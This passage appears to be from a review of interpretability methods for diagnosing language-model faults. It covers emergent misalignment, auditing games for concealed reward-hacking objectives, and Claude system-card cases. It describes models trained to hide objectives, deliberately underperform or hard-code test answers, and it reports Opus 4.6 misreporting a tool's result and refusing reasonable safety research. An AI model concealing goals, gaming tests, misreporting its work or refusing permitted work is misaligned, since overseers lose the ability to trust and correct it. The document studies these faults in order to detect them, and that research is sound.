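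Most of the valid proofs were written by people and the invalid ones by models, so the method might have detected who wrote a proof rather than whether it was valid. Noël tested this by deleting or corrupting steps in human proofs to make 40 flawed versions, and the statistics shifted clearly. The evidence from proofs written by models is weaker, because only one statistic separated 16 valid proofs from 16 invalid ones.

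Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, tested four fast detectors on the harder task of finding the first wrong step in solutions that human experts had marked. They kept all solutions to a problem together, so no test problem appeared in training. They also added a measure called curvature, which compares the strength of each attention connection with that of its neighbours. Computing curvature added about 21 milliseconds to the model's usual 118.

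Kim and colleagues' score combines the share of correct solutions that a detector leaves unflagged with the share of wrong solutions in which its first flag falls on exactly the right step. The detectors scored between 0.18 and 0.33 without curvature and between 0.19 and 0.35 with it. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.35 would mean that the detector left about a third of correct solutions unflagged and flagged the right step first in about a third of wrong ones. They didn't test the graph classifier, so it is unknown whether the extra work of building attribution graphs would improve results on this task.

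### Predicting an error without explaining it

A detector can predict errors from something that doesn't cause them, such as the difficulty of the problem. If a model often fails on long multiplications, a detector that recognises long multiplications will predict many of its errors without identifying what goes wrong in any of them.

Yuan and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect can be. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, their probe predicted whether a solution was wrong with an AUROC of about 95. They then had the model solve the same problems several times and compared its right and wrong attempts at each, which removes differences in difficulty. The wrong attempts still scored higher, but by only 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 65 if the scores follow a bell curve. Across the four models they compared this way, this figure ranged from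 54 to 69. When the probe chose among 12 attempts at the same problem, its choice was right only 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for the most common answer.

The team also tried to correct errors using the probe. Steering the models away from the direction that the probe associated with errors raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and copying activations from correct solutions into wrong ones never raised it. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Two solutions to the same problem differ in wording, so misaligned tokens could have spoiled the copying, as they may have in Sandoval's first attempt at a repair. In one small test, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages would fit a set of 15 problems, so the gain may come from only two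 of them.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare right and wrong attempts at the same expression, which would be a useful addition. Their graphs are also weak as explanations because each one traces what the model will write after the step is complete. By then the mistake is already in the text, so the classifier may detect how the model reacts to a wrong line rather than what produced it.

A repeat of the experiment used graphs from the end of the previous step, before the model had begun the one in question. The AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and hardly changed on word problems. Much of the signal is therefore present before the error, but we would expect the same result from a classifier that recognises difficult steps. Neither version of the experiment necessarily traces the token where the wrong operation or number first appears.

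The structure of the graph also matters less than the study's emphasis on it suggests. Removing the measures of shape, such as density and path length, lowered the AUROC on arithmetic by 1.6 points, while removing the measures of how active and influential the features were lowered it by 4.2 points.

### Two repaired calculations

The stronger claim, that the graphs reveal causes, depends on interventions. The first example is the expression (7*((5+9)+7)). The model correctly began with 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early:

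7 × 14 = 98, and 98 + 7 = 105

The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the team traced it to a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model now added first and got the right answer:

14 + 7 = 21, and 7 × 21 = 147

In the second example, (-(5+(4*9))), the model correctly computed 41 but then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. The team attributed the error to the model's failure to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. When they amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied −1 by 41 and got the correct answer, −41.

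The first repair shows that the feature contributed to the wrong choice, at least in the substituted model. But the feature's position in the last layer limits what it can explain. Only the conversion into logits follows that layer, so the feature can only raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. The wrong step began with the word "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add". Zeroing the feature may only have stopped the model from writing "Multiply", in which case forbidding that word would have worked just as well. The reason the model preferred to multiply would then lie in earlier layers, which the intervention did not change.

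The second repair is weaker evidence about what caused the error, because amplifying a feature enough can overcome an error regardless of its cause. In both examples, the team also knew the right answer, so it knew whether to weaken or strengthen the feature.

A good control for the first repair would move the brackets and keep the numbers. In ((7*(5+9))+7), the correct second step is to multiply 7 by 14, and the answer is 105. If zeroing the feature corrected the model's answer to the original expression and left this one unchanged, it would have improved the model's handling of brackets. If the model now added first and answered 147, the intervention would only have made it less likely to multiply.

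The team should also repeat the intervention on many errors, and compare it with zeroing other features that are equally active and have as much influence on the output. They had enough errors to do this, about 1,900 (1.2%) of the 155,434 arithmetic steps. They don't report how many they tried to repair, so we can't estimate from the two successes how often the method works. The repair in *CodeCircuit* has the same limitation. *CodeCircuit* reports that zeroing one feature corrected a faulty line in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, and mentions other successes but gives no count.

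The diagnosis concerns a version of Llama with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers. Zhao and colleagues report that the original model solved 94.83% of the expressions with three operators and 52.8% of those with ten, but they give no such figures for the modified version. They also don't make clear whether they added the transcoders' reconstruction error back into it. According to the main text, all computation passes through the transcoders, but the list of graph measures includes the influence of error nodes. If they did add the error back, the two models would give the same output until someone intervened. Otherwise, the modified version could make mistakes that the original doesn't, or make the same mistakes for different reasons.

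They could settle this for the first example by repeating the repair in the original model. If z is the feature's activation and d is the vector it adds to the running state, the intervention would change the real layer's output m to

m′ = m − z d

An answer of 147 would show that the feature's direction also affects the choice between adding and multiplying in Llama itself.

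## Experiments in which researchers planted the fault

No one knows for certain why Llama multiplied too early in Zhao and colleagues' example, so their diagnosis can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the fault themselves. They might train a classifier on data in which an irrelevant clue always predicts the right answer, or train a chat model to behave in a way that it conceals. Because they know what they planted, they can tell whether a diagnosis is right. They can also compare the faulty model with a version that lacks the fault.

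When researchers plant a fault, they know which training caused it but not which internal parts of the model produce it. They can confirm that a classifier relies on gender, for example, but they still need the same interventions and controls as for a natural error before claiming that a particular feature is responsible.

### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) planted a gender bias in a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was linear and read the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The team tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

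It named the right profession for 61.9% of these people. In 87.4% of cases its answer matched the person's gender, meaning that it answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. Let a be its accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

profession accuracy = (a + b) / 2
gender match = (a + 1 − b) / 2

Solving these gives a = 99.3% and b = 24.5%. The classifier was almost always right when gender and profession were paired as in the training data, and wrong about three times in four when they weren't.

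The team repaired the classifier with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which needs no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. To find a circuit, they first used integrated gradients with ten points to estimate how much zeroing each sparse-autoencoder feature in the language model would change the classifier's log-probability for the correct label on the biased data. The circuit consisted of the 67 features with large enough effects.

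They then inspected each feature by hand, reading the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and checking which tokens' probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. In an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same biased biographies to recover any accuracy lost through the ablation.

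| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender match | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
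| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time. The concept bottleneck, a rival method, gives the classifier only scores for how closely the model's activations resemble each of a list of named concepts. SHIFT with retraining did better than the concept bottleneck on every measure and matched the profession accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data.

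The team also tried automatically choosing which features to ablate, by measuring which ones most affected gender predictions on the balanced data. Ablating these features gave the same profession accuracy as ablating those chosen by hand, which suggests that the human judgements were good. The 62.9% for the worst group must be a mistake, because the other two figures in that row imply an average accuracy of 84.2% for female professors and male nurses. If one group scored 62.9%, the other would have to score 105.5%.

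Neurons worked much less well, and the team gave up on judging them by hand because almost none were interpretable. These neurons were single coordinates of the same activation vectors, so the result isn't evidence against the feed-forward neurons that Arora and colleagues later used.

The experiment shows that ablating the selected features removed most of the planted bias. It is weaker evidence for SHIFT's main attraction, that it can discover a bias nobody suspects, because the researchers who judged the features had planted the bias themselves. A stricter test would give the 67 features to people who knew only that the classifier was supposed to recognise professions.

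### Deleting the gendered words

A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task was too easy. Ten of the 55 ablated features came from the embedding, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them. Ablating only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the full method's 88.5% and 76.0%. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Features for individual words therefore account for much of the repair, especially in the worst group.

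The critique also describes a simpler repair, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies before training. A classifier that read the language model's first layer then reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The original classifier read layer 4, where the same deletion gave only 86.5%. At that layer, SHIFT was slightly better than deletion before retraining and clearly better after it. A classifier that used only another model's embeddings reached 92.7% after the deletion, so a language model is hardly necessary for this task.

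Unlike deleting words, SHIFT does not in principle require anyone to know that gender is the problem. But the experiment supports only limited conclusions, because a shortcut that consists of a few words is visible in the model's input, and most errors that researchers want to diagnose are not. Removing only the 45 later features did raise accuracy from about 62% to 84%, which is some evidence that SHIFT can also remove a bias after the model has processed the words.

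### SHIFT as a test of autoencoders

Other researchers have since used SHIFT mainly to compare sparse autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it by replacing the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They applied it to Pythia-70M and to Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, and added a dataset of Amazon reviews. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

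S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

Here A_biased is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_ablated is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. With the figures from the original experiment, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Ablating only the ten embedding features would score 0.76.

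Karvonen's team found that two newer kinds of autoencoder, TopK and JumpReLU, removed the bias better than the standard kind. A single autoencoder of a newer kind was enough for a good result, whereas the original experiment had needed autoencoders throughout the model. The automated judge agreed only moderately with the researchers' own labels, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the scores with and without the judge's filter were highly correlated (r = 0.81).

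*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, replaces the judge with a second classifier, trained to predict the unwanted attribute, that selects the features. This is fast and avoids the judge's errors, but someone must first name the attribute and label examples of it. The automated score therefore measures whether an autoencoder separates gender from profession, not whether anyone could have discovered the bias by reading the features.

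Even as a measure of separation, the score has serious problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recorded it at many points while training autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. When the test ablated 500 features, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse. When the test ablated ten features, the score still fell for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin also used artificial data with known true features, and found that the score became negatively correlated with the autoencoders' real quality when the test ablated many features.

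Karvonen's team had reported the opposite, that scores rose on average during training. The two studies used different layers, amounts of training and numbers of ablated features, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Chanin's conclusion that the score should not be used to rank autoencoders means that a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder would help with another fault. It doesn't undermine the original repair, because Marks and colleagues measured that directly by the accuracy of one classifier.

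### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

A planted fault can spread well beyond the subject of the training data. Researchers had already found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning (a short period of further training) on code with security flaws. This spread is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

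The team at OpenAI knew that the bad examples had caused this behaviour, because models trained on correct examples from the same subjects did not show it. They wanted to know why such narrow training had such broad effects. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, and used it to compare the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased and kept the top 1,000.

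They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features and looked for those that made its answers most malicious without making more than 10% of them incoherent. Ten features stood out, and the strongest activated on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others activated on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Steering the original GPT-4o by raising the toxic persona feature made it give malicious answers, and lowering the feature in the misaligned models made them give fewer. Wang and colleagues could also distinguish all the misaligned models they compared from the aligned ones by how much the feature's activation had increased. They propose that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice, along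 with their other habits.

This explanation is plausible, but the planted training can't confirm it, because the team knew they had trained the model on bad advice but not whether this had strengthened a character. The steering results show that the feature can produce and suppress the behaviour. The experiments on fine-tuned models are better evidence because they change the fault itself. Even there, the researchers selected features using the same 44 questions on which they reported the main steering results.

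The toxic persona feature is also only part of the cause. On a wider set of questions, steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. Different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that the first study had ignored, those whose activation had fallen most during fine-tuning. Reactivating some of these also made the faulty models behave well. But many of the features most effective at this did little to make the original model misbehave when suppressed, so losing one of them was usually not enough to cause the fault.

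The toxic persona feature gave an early warning of misalignment, whether or not it was the whole cause. The team mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, and the feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. The models still scored 0% on the test for malicious answers at that level. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. However, the researchers already knew which feature to watch.

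### Repair by further training

The most effective repair did not use the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on secure code instead. After 35 steps of four examples each, its rate of malicious answers was 0.1%, and the team considered the one remaining case ambiguous. (They report 120 examples, but 35 steps of four make 140.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a rate of 0.5%.

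Retraining on either health advice or secure code mostly stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects, but secure code also reduced the original tendency to write insecure code. At the end, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their starting levels even after 180 steps.

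Retraining on any good examples seems to help, so its success is weak evidence that the toxic persona feature was the cause. Retraining could lower that feature, restore the helpful ones or change something else. The same caution applies to SHIFT's last step, but its result is easier to interpret. The original classifier had already trained on the biased biographies and learned to use gender, so retraining on them without the ablation would have been very unlikely to remove the bias.

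### Attribution instead of activation differences

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning may reveal many changes unrelated to its fault. It also requires two closely related models, only one of which has the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to avoid both problems by studying a single model that responded sometimes well and sometimes badly to the same prompt.

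For each feature, they estimated how much it had favoured the bad reply over the good one. Since both replies follow the same prompt, the activations on the prompt are identical, and their difference in attribution simplifies to

Δ = −((g_bad − g_good) · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation vector at a token of the prompt, and ā is its average over many other prompts. Each g is the gradient of a reply's log-loss, the negative of its log-probability. The first factor measures whether the direction favours the bad reply, and the second measures whether it is unusually active on this prompt. A feature scores highly only if it does both. The researchers averaged the result over tokens and pairs of replies.

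The two methods can disagree. Suppose fine-tuning has raised feature A by 4.0 and feature B by 0.5, and that each is above its usual level on the prompt by its own increase. If A hardly favours the bad reply, with a first factor of 0.01, its score is 0.04. If B strongly favours it, with a first factor of 0.6, its score is 0.30. Attribution then ranks B above A, the reverse of the ranking from comparing activations.

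Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested both methods on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of replies. They steered with each of the top 100 features from each method. The attribution list contained more features that could reduce the faulty model's misbehaviour or produce misbehaviour in a model without the fault, and the average effect was larger. Attribution also did better on a second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 148 pairs for that model. They don't explain how it acquired the fault, so the fault may not have been planted.

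The researchers expect the advantage to grow after broader training, when more features change for unrelated reasons, but they did not test this. They also point out that saturation can make the estimate poor, as it can for other attribution scores. The formula uses only activations on the prompt, so the method can't detect a feature that becomes active after the model has started to write its reply.

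The same feature ranked first for both models. It responds to heated political argument, and the researchers called it "provocative". Steering with it also had the strongest effect, raising malicious answers by 53% and unwanted endorsements by 40%. The feature might be a single cause of both faults, or it might just make a model's replies more extreme on any subject. Researchers could check by looking for it in models with unrelated faults, such as poor arithmetic. If it also ranked first there, it would explain little about either of the original faults.

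### Searching for a hidden objective

In all of these experiments, the investigators knew what the fault was. In an auditing game, one group plants a fault and another group searches for it without knowing what it is. For one such game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that examined the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

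This is good evidence that people can find a concealed objective without being told what it is. But four teams are too few to measure how much inspecting the model's internals adds to reading data or talking to the model. Teams differ in skill, and a team that has learned the answer can't search again with other tools. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

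To run more trials, Sheshadri's team replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on fictional documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

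| Tools available to the agent | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Conversation and varied openings for replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation and simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and varied texts to continue | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools used only the model's outputs. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent read the results. The most successful tool had the model continue a piece of plain text instead of answering a question. It worked especially well on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of attempts, presumably because those models reproduced text similar to their training documents.

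The team tested five internal tools, whose usefulness depended on the model's training. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models trained on conversations. When the team used a stronger training method that also penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on average.

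Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. With one of these models, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone. With an autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that used only the model's outputs.

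Some failures came from the agent rather than the tools. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent did not work out what these features meant and asked general questions about puzzles. In other cases, honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those confessions. A more capable agent, or a person, might get more from the same tools, so these results measure how useful the tools were to one investigator.

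Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a similarly mixed pattern with medical biases. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent then examined 163 of these models, and a judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. Three internal tools helped the agent identify the racial bias, but steering lowered its average score on the age bias by 0.21. Without internal tools, the agent did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), so reading the output of such models may be enough to identify the bias.

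### Whether planted faults are easier to find

The main objection to these experiments is that a planted fault may stand out more than a natural one. Researchers usually plant the fault through brief, narrow training, so it may be the largest difference between the altered model and the original. Sheshadri's team cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable set of internal representations, and warn that faults from broader training could be harder to find.

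Wang and colleagues at OpenAI make the same point about the toxic persona feature. They knew what behaviour to look for, could produce it with a prepared list of questions, and had copies of the model from before and after a brief fine-tuning. The bad behaviour was prominent enough for an automated grader to recognise. A company that suspects an unknown problem in a model after months of varied training would have none of these advantages.

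Planting can also make a fault harder to find, because researchers may train the model to conceal it, as in the auditing games. Llama's mistake about 9.11 and 9.8, by contrast, appears openly in its answers. Planting can damage the model too. Wang, Bau and Wallace took 80 existing models that followed hidden decision rules and retrained them with a gentler method that compares preferred and rejected answers. The more general ability a model regained, the better the logit lens tended to become at revealing its rule. A tool may therefore fail on a planted fault because the model is damaged.

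The effect doesn't always go in that direction. Among the models biased against women in the medical study, an internal tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. Among the models with a racial bias, it revealed more in those that had kept more medical knowledge. These correlations don't establish that ability caused the difference, but they make it unsafe to assume that planted faults are always easier to diagnose, or to apply a success rate from one training method to another.

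Knowing which fault was planted isn't always enough to judge whether a diagnosis is correct. Llama 3.3 70B had quirks of its own before Sheshadri's team planted anything, so an agent could report a genuine problem and get no credit for it. All 56 of the team's models also contained a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions were to find one, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a healthy model. Including some models with no planted fault would measure those false alarms. Planting faults in other models through a few bad examples scattered across a long and varied training run would make the search more realistic.

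## Investigations of unwanted behaviour in released models

Anthropic has used attribution graphs and similar tools to investigate faults that arose in its own Claude models during ordinary training. Because nobody planted these faults, investigators have to test a diagnosis by intervening on the model or, if they work for the developer, by checking the training data. Several of Anthropic's published diagnoses were not tested in either way. A team mostly from Google DeepMind has also diagnosed a fault in open models, so outsiders can repeat the work.

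### Invented answers about familiar names

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to find out why the model named a paper for Karpathy but not for Batson.

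They began with the simpler question of which sport a person plays. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it responded that it was sorry but could find no record of him. Fine-tuning had trained the chat version to decline such questions, so the team looked for the mechanism that stopped it from guessing.

A group of "can't answer" features seem to be active by default in chats, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The name Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". Karpathy's name appears to have a similar effect, since it activated several of the same features, though more weakly. The familiar name may therefore have switched off the default refusal even though the model lacked information about what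 he had written.

The team tested this account by changing the features in Haiku itself, not just in a copy with transcoders.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Lower known-answer features | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise unfamiliar-name features | Does not decline |
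| Batson's paper | Raise known-answer features | Invents an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Lower known-answer features substantially | Eventually declines |

Most of these results support the explanation, except that raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their natural activations, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

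Lowering the known-answer features corrected the mistake about Karpathy, but it also made the model express uncertainty about Jordan, whose sport it can name correctly. The intervention may just make the model more likely to decline, whether or not it can answer correctly. A repair would need to stop the model from inventing a paper by Karpathy while still letting it name his field. Lindsey and colleagues do not report testing whether the intervention does both, and they report no change to the released model.

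If their explanation is right, invented answers should be most common for people who are famous enough for the model to recognise but about whom it has learned few facts, and rarer for both celebrities and complete unknowns. Anyone could check this without seeing inside a model.

The same study examined a prompt that hid a dangerous word in a puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote the word and began to answer before it declined to continue. According to the attribution graph, the model worked out the letters separately and never combined them into an internal representation of the word. This would explain why it did not refuse at once, without supposing that it recognised the word and failed to treat it as dangerous. The model also had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, which fits this account.

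Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and they say that even these explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their own judgement of a method they built, and the prompts weren't a random sample of the model's errors. A company that used the method on users' complaints might therefore explain more or less than a quarter of them.

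### Activation oracles and the Opus 4.6 cases

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku, applies attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders to several faults. It also uses activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. Earlier oracles answered researchers' questions about the activations, but the ones in this card write free-form explanations. For example, after the first line of a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot, the oracle predicted that the next line would mention a rabbit.

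An oracle's descriptions are easy to read but hard to check, because they can include plausible details that the activations don't contain. Anthropic made its oracle by fine-tuning an early version of Opus 4.6, so the oracle may also share the tendencies of the model it describes.

| Behaviour | Diagnosis | Intervention or training evidence | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported a tool's result | An answer computed earlier outweighed the tool's | None | None |
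| Replied in the wrong language | The model had guessed the user's native language | None | Seen in earlier versions, but no repair described |
| Wavered between two answers | The model had memorised a wrong answer | The training label was wrong | None |
| Refused to help with safety research | The model classed the request as harmful | None | Refusals fell from about 60% to 14% |
| Cited instructions that nobody had given | The prompt resembled a published experiment | None for this model | Much rarer in the final version, without a targeted repair |

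### A tool result reported wrongly

In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the output of a tool that had returned a wrong or surprising result. In one case, the tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found active features related to deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model had misled the user deliberately.

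The attribution graph showed two competing influences on the answer. One came from the tool's output, through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other came from the user's original question, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool. The model had apparently computed an answer while reading the question, and it gave that answer instead of the tool's. Anthropic considers this a more benign explanation than an intention to deceive.

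Features for deception and deliberate errors became active only after the model had written 491. At the next token, the oracle described the reply as deceptive. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They conclude that the model inserted the number because of its earlier calculation and then represented its own statement as misleading.

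The graph is good evidence of where the number came from, but weaker evidence of intent. A model trying to mislead the user would also need a source for the false report, and its own calculation would be an obvious one. Anthropic also does not explain why the model drew more on its earlier calculation than on the tool's output. The timing of the deception features is better evidence for the benign explanation, although a relevant feature could have been active earlier and gone unnoticed.

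Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature would test the diagnosis directly, because the model should then report 492. Anthropic does not describe such an experiment. A user could run a rougher test by having a tool return something the model can't work out, such as a random number or a current share price. If an earlier calculation causes the misreporting, the model should report these values correctly, even when they are surprising. If it replaced an unlikely share price with a more plausible one, the graph would explain this episode but not the wider pattern.

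### Replies in the wrong language

Earlier versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one example, a distressed user wrote late at night that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were drinking vodka. The model replied in Russian. The oracle's output already mentioned Russian at the word "next", several words before "vodka", and an autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same point.

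The researchers then applied the oracle to every token in five transcripts, which ended with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the oracle mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and more often than it mentioned other languages.

This is reasonable evidence that the model had guessed a native language early. To show that the guess caused the switch, the researchers would need to suppress it and see whether the model answered in English. They would also need to compare the five transcripts with ordinary replies, since all five contained the fault. If the model often guesses a user's native language and still answers in English, the guess alone does not explain the switch.

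Anthropic doesn't identify any training data that produced the habit. The company saw the habit in model versions it never released, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce it.

### Wavering between two answers

During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes switched repeatedly between two answers, a behaviour that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem, the model reached the equation

−(1/2)S = −12

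which gives S = 24. It worked this out several times but kept writing 48, blamed a demon, and finally submitted 48.

The cause was probably an error in the training data. The label for this problem was 48, so training had rewarded the model for the wrong answer. The attribution graph traced its answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while it read the problem, and the oracle described 48 as the standard answer. The model seems to have memorised 48 and then calculated 24, and neither answer fully replaced the other.

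This is the best-supported diagnosis in the Opus 4.6 card, because the training label is evidence that does not depend on the interpretability tools. In effect, Anthropic had planted a fault by accident. But the company says only that it often saw the behaviour on problems with wrong labels, and gives no rates. Suppose that 2% of labels were wrong and that half of all thrashing episodes involved those problems. Thrashing would then be 49 times as likely on a wrongly labelled problem as on a correctly labelled one:

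(0.5 / 0.02) / (0.5 / 0.98) = 49

If half of the labels were wrong, the same share of episodes would show no connection at all.

Anthropic could test the diagnosis further by giving the problem to a version of the model saved before it trained on the wrong label. If the diagnosis is right, that version should answer 24 without wavering. Training another copy with the correct label would test the repair. Anthropic reports neither experiment in the card, but it does report seeing no such distress in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to arise often outside training.

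The behaviour reappeared in Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) describes a coding task in which the model repeatedly announced a final decision and then reversed it. A language model that rated the tone of the training transcripts classed 22% as frustrated, compared with 18% for Opus 4.7. Prolonged uncertainty and outbursts of swearing became rarer by the end of training, and Anthropic says this happened indirectly. The card does not link the coding example to a wrong label, so wavering may have more than one cause.

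### Refusals and a remembered experiment

Anthropic also tried to make Opus 4.6 more willing to help with AI safety research. Its predecessors had refused about 60% of a set of reasonable requests, while Opus 4.6 refused 14%. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar improvement on its own tasks, where refusals fell from 60% for Opus 4.5 to 26% for Opus 4.6.

To explain the refusals that remained, the researchers examined a request for software that would make safety tests look more realistic. Features for harmful requests and deception were active on the user's text before the model began to reply, which suggests that it had classed the request as harmful. The model also argued, oddly, that more realistic tests would undermine safety testing. The researchers checked whether this was a false excuse and found no additional signs of concealment. This is only weak evidence against concealment,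 because an autoencoder may have no feature for a given kind of it. The card doesn't attribute the fall in refusals to the diagnosis, so the improvement isn't evidence that the diagnosis is right.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 cited instructions to serve the interests of Jones Foods, although it had received none. Jones Foods is a company in a fictional scenario from a 2024 experiment on AI models, and the prompt used formatting from that experiment. Claude Opus 4 had made the same mistake, which Anthropic attributes to training on transcripts released with the study.

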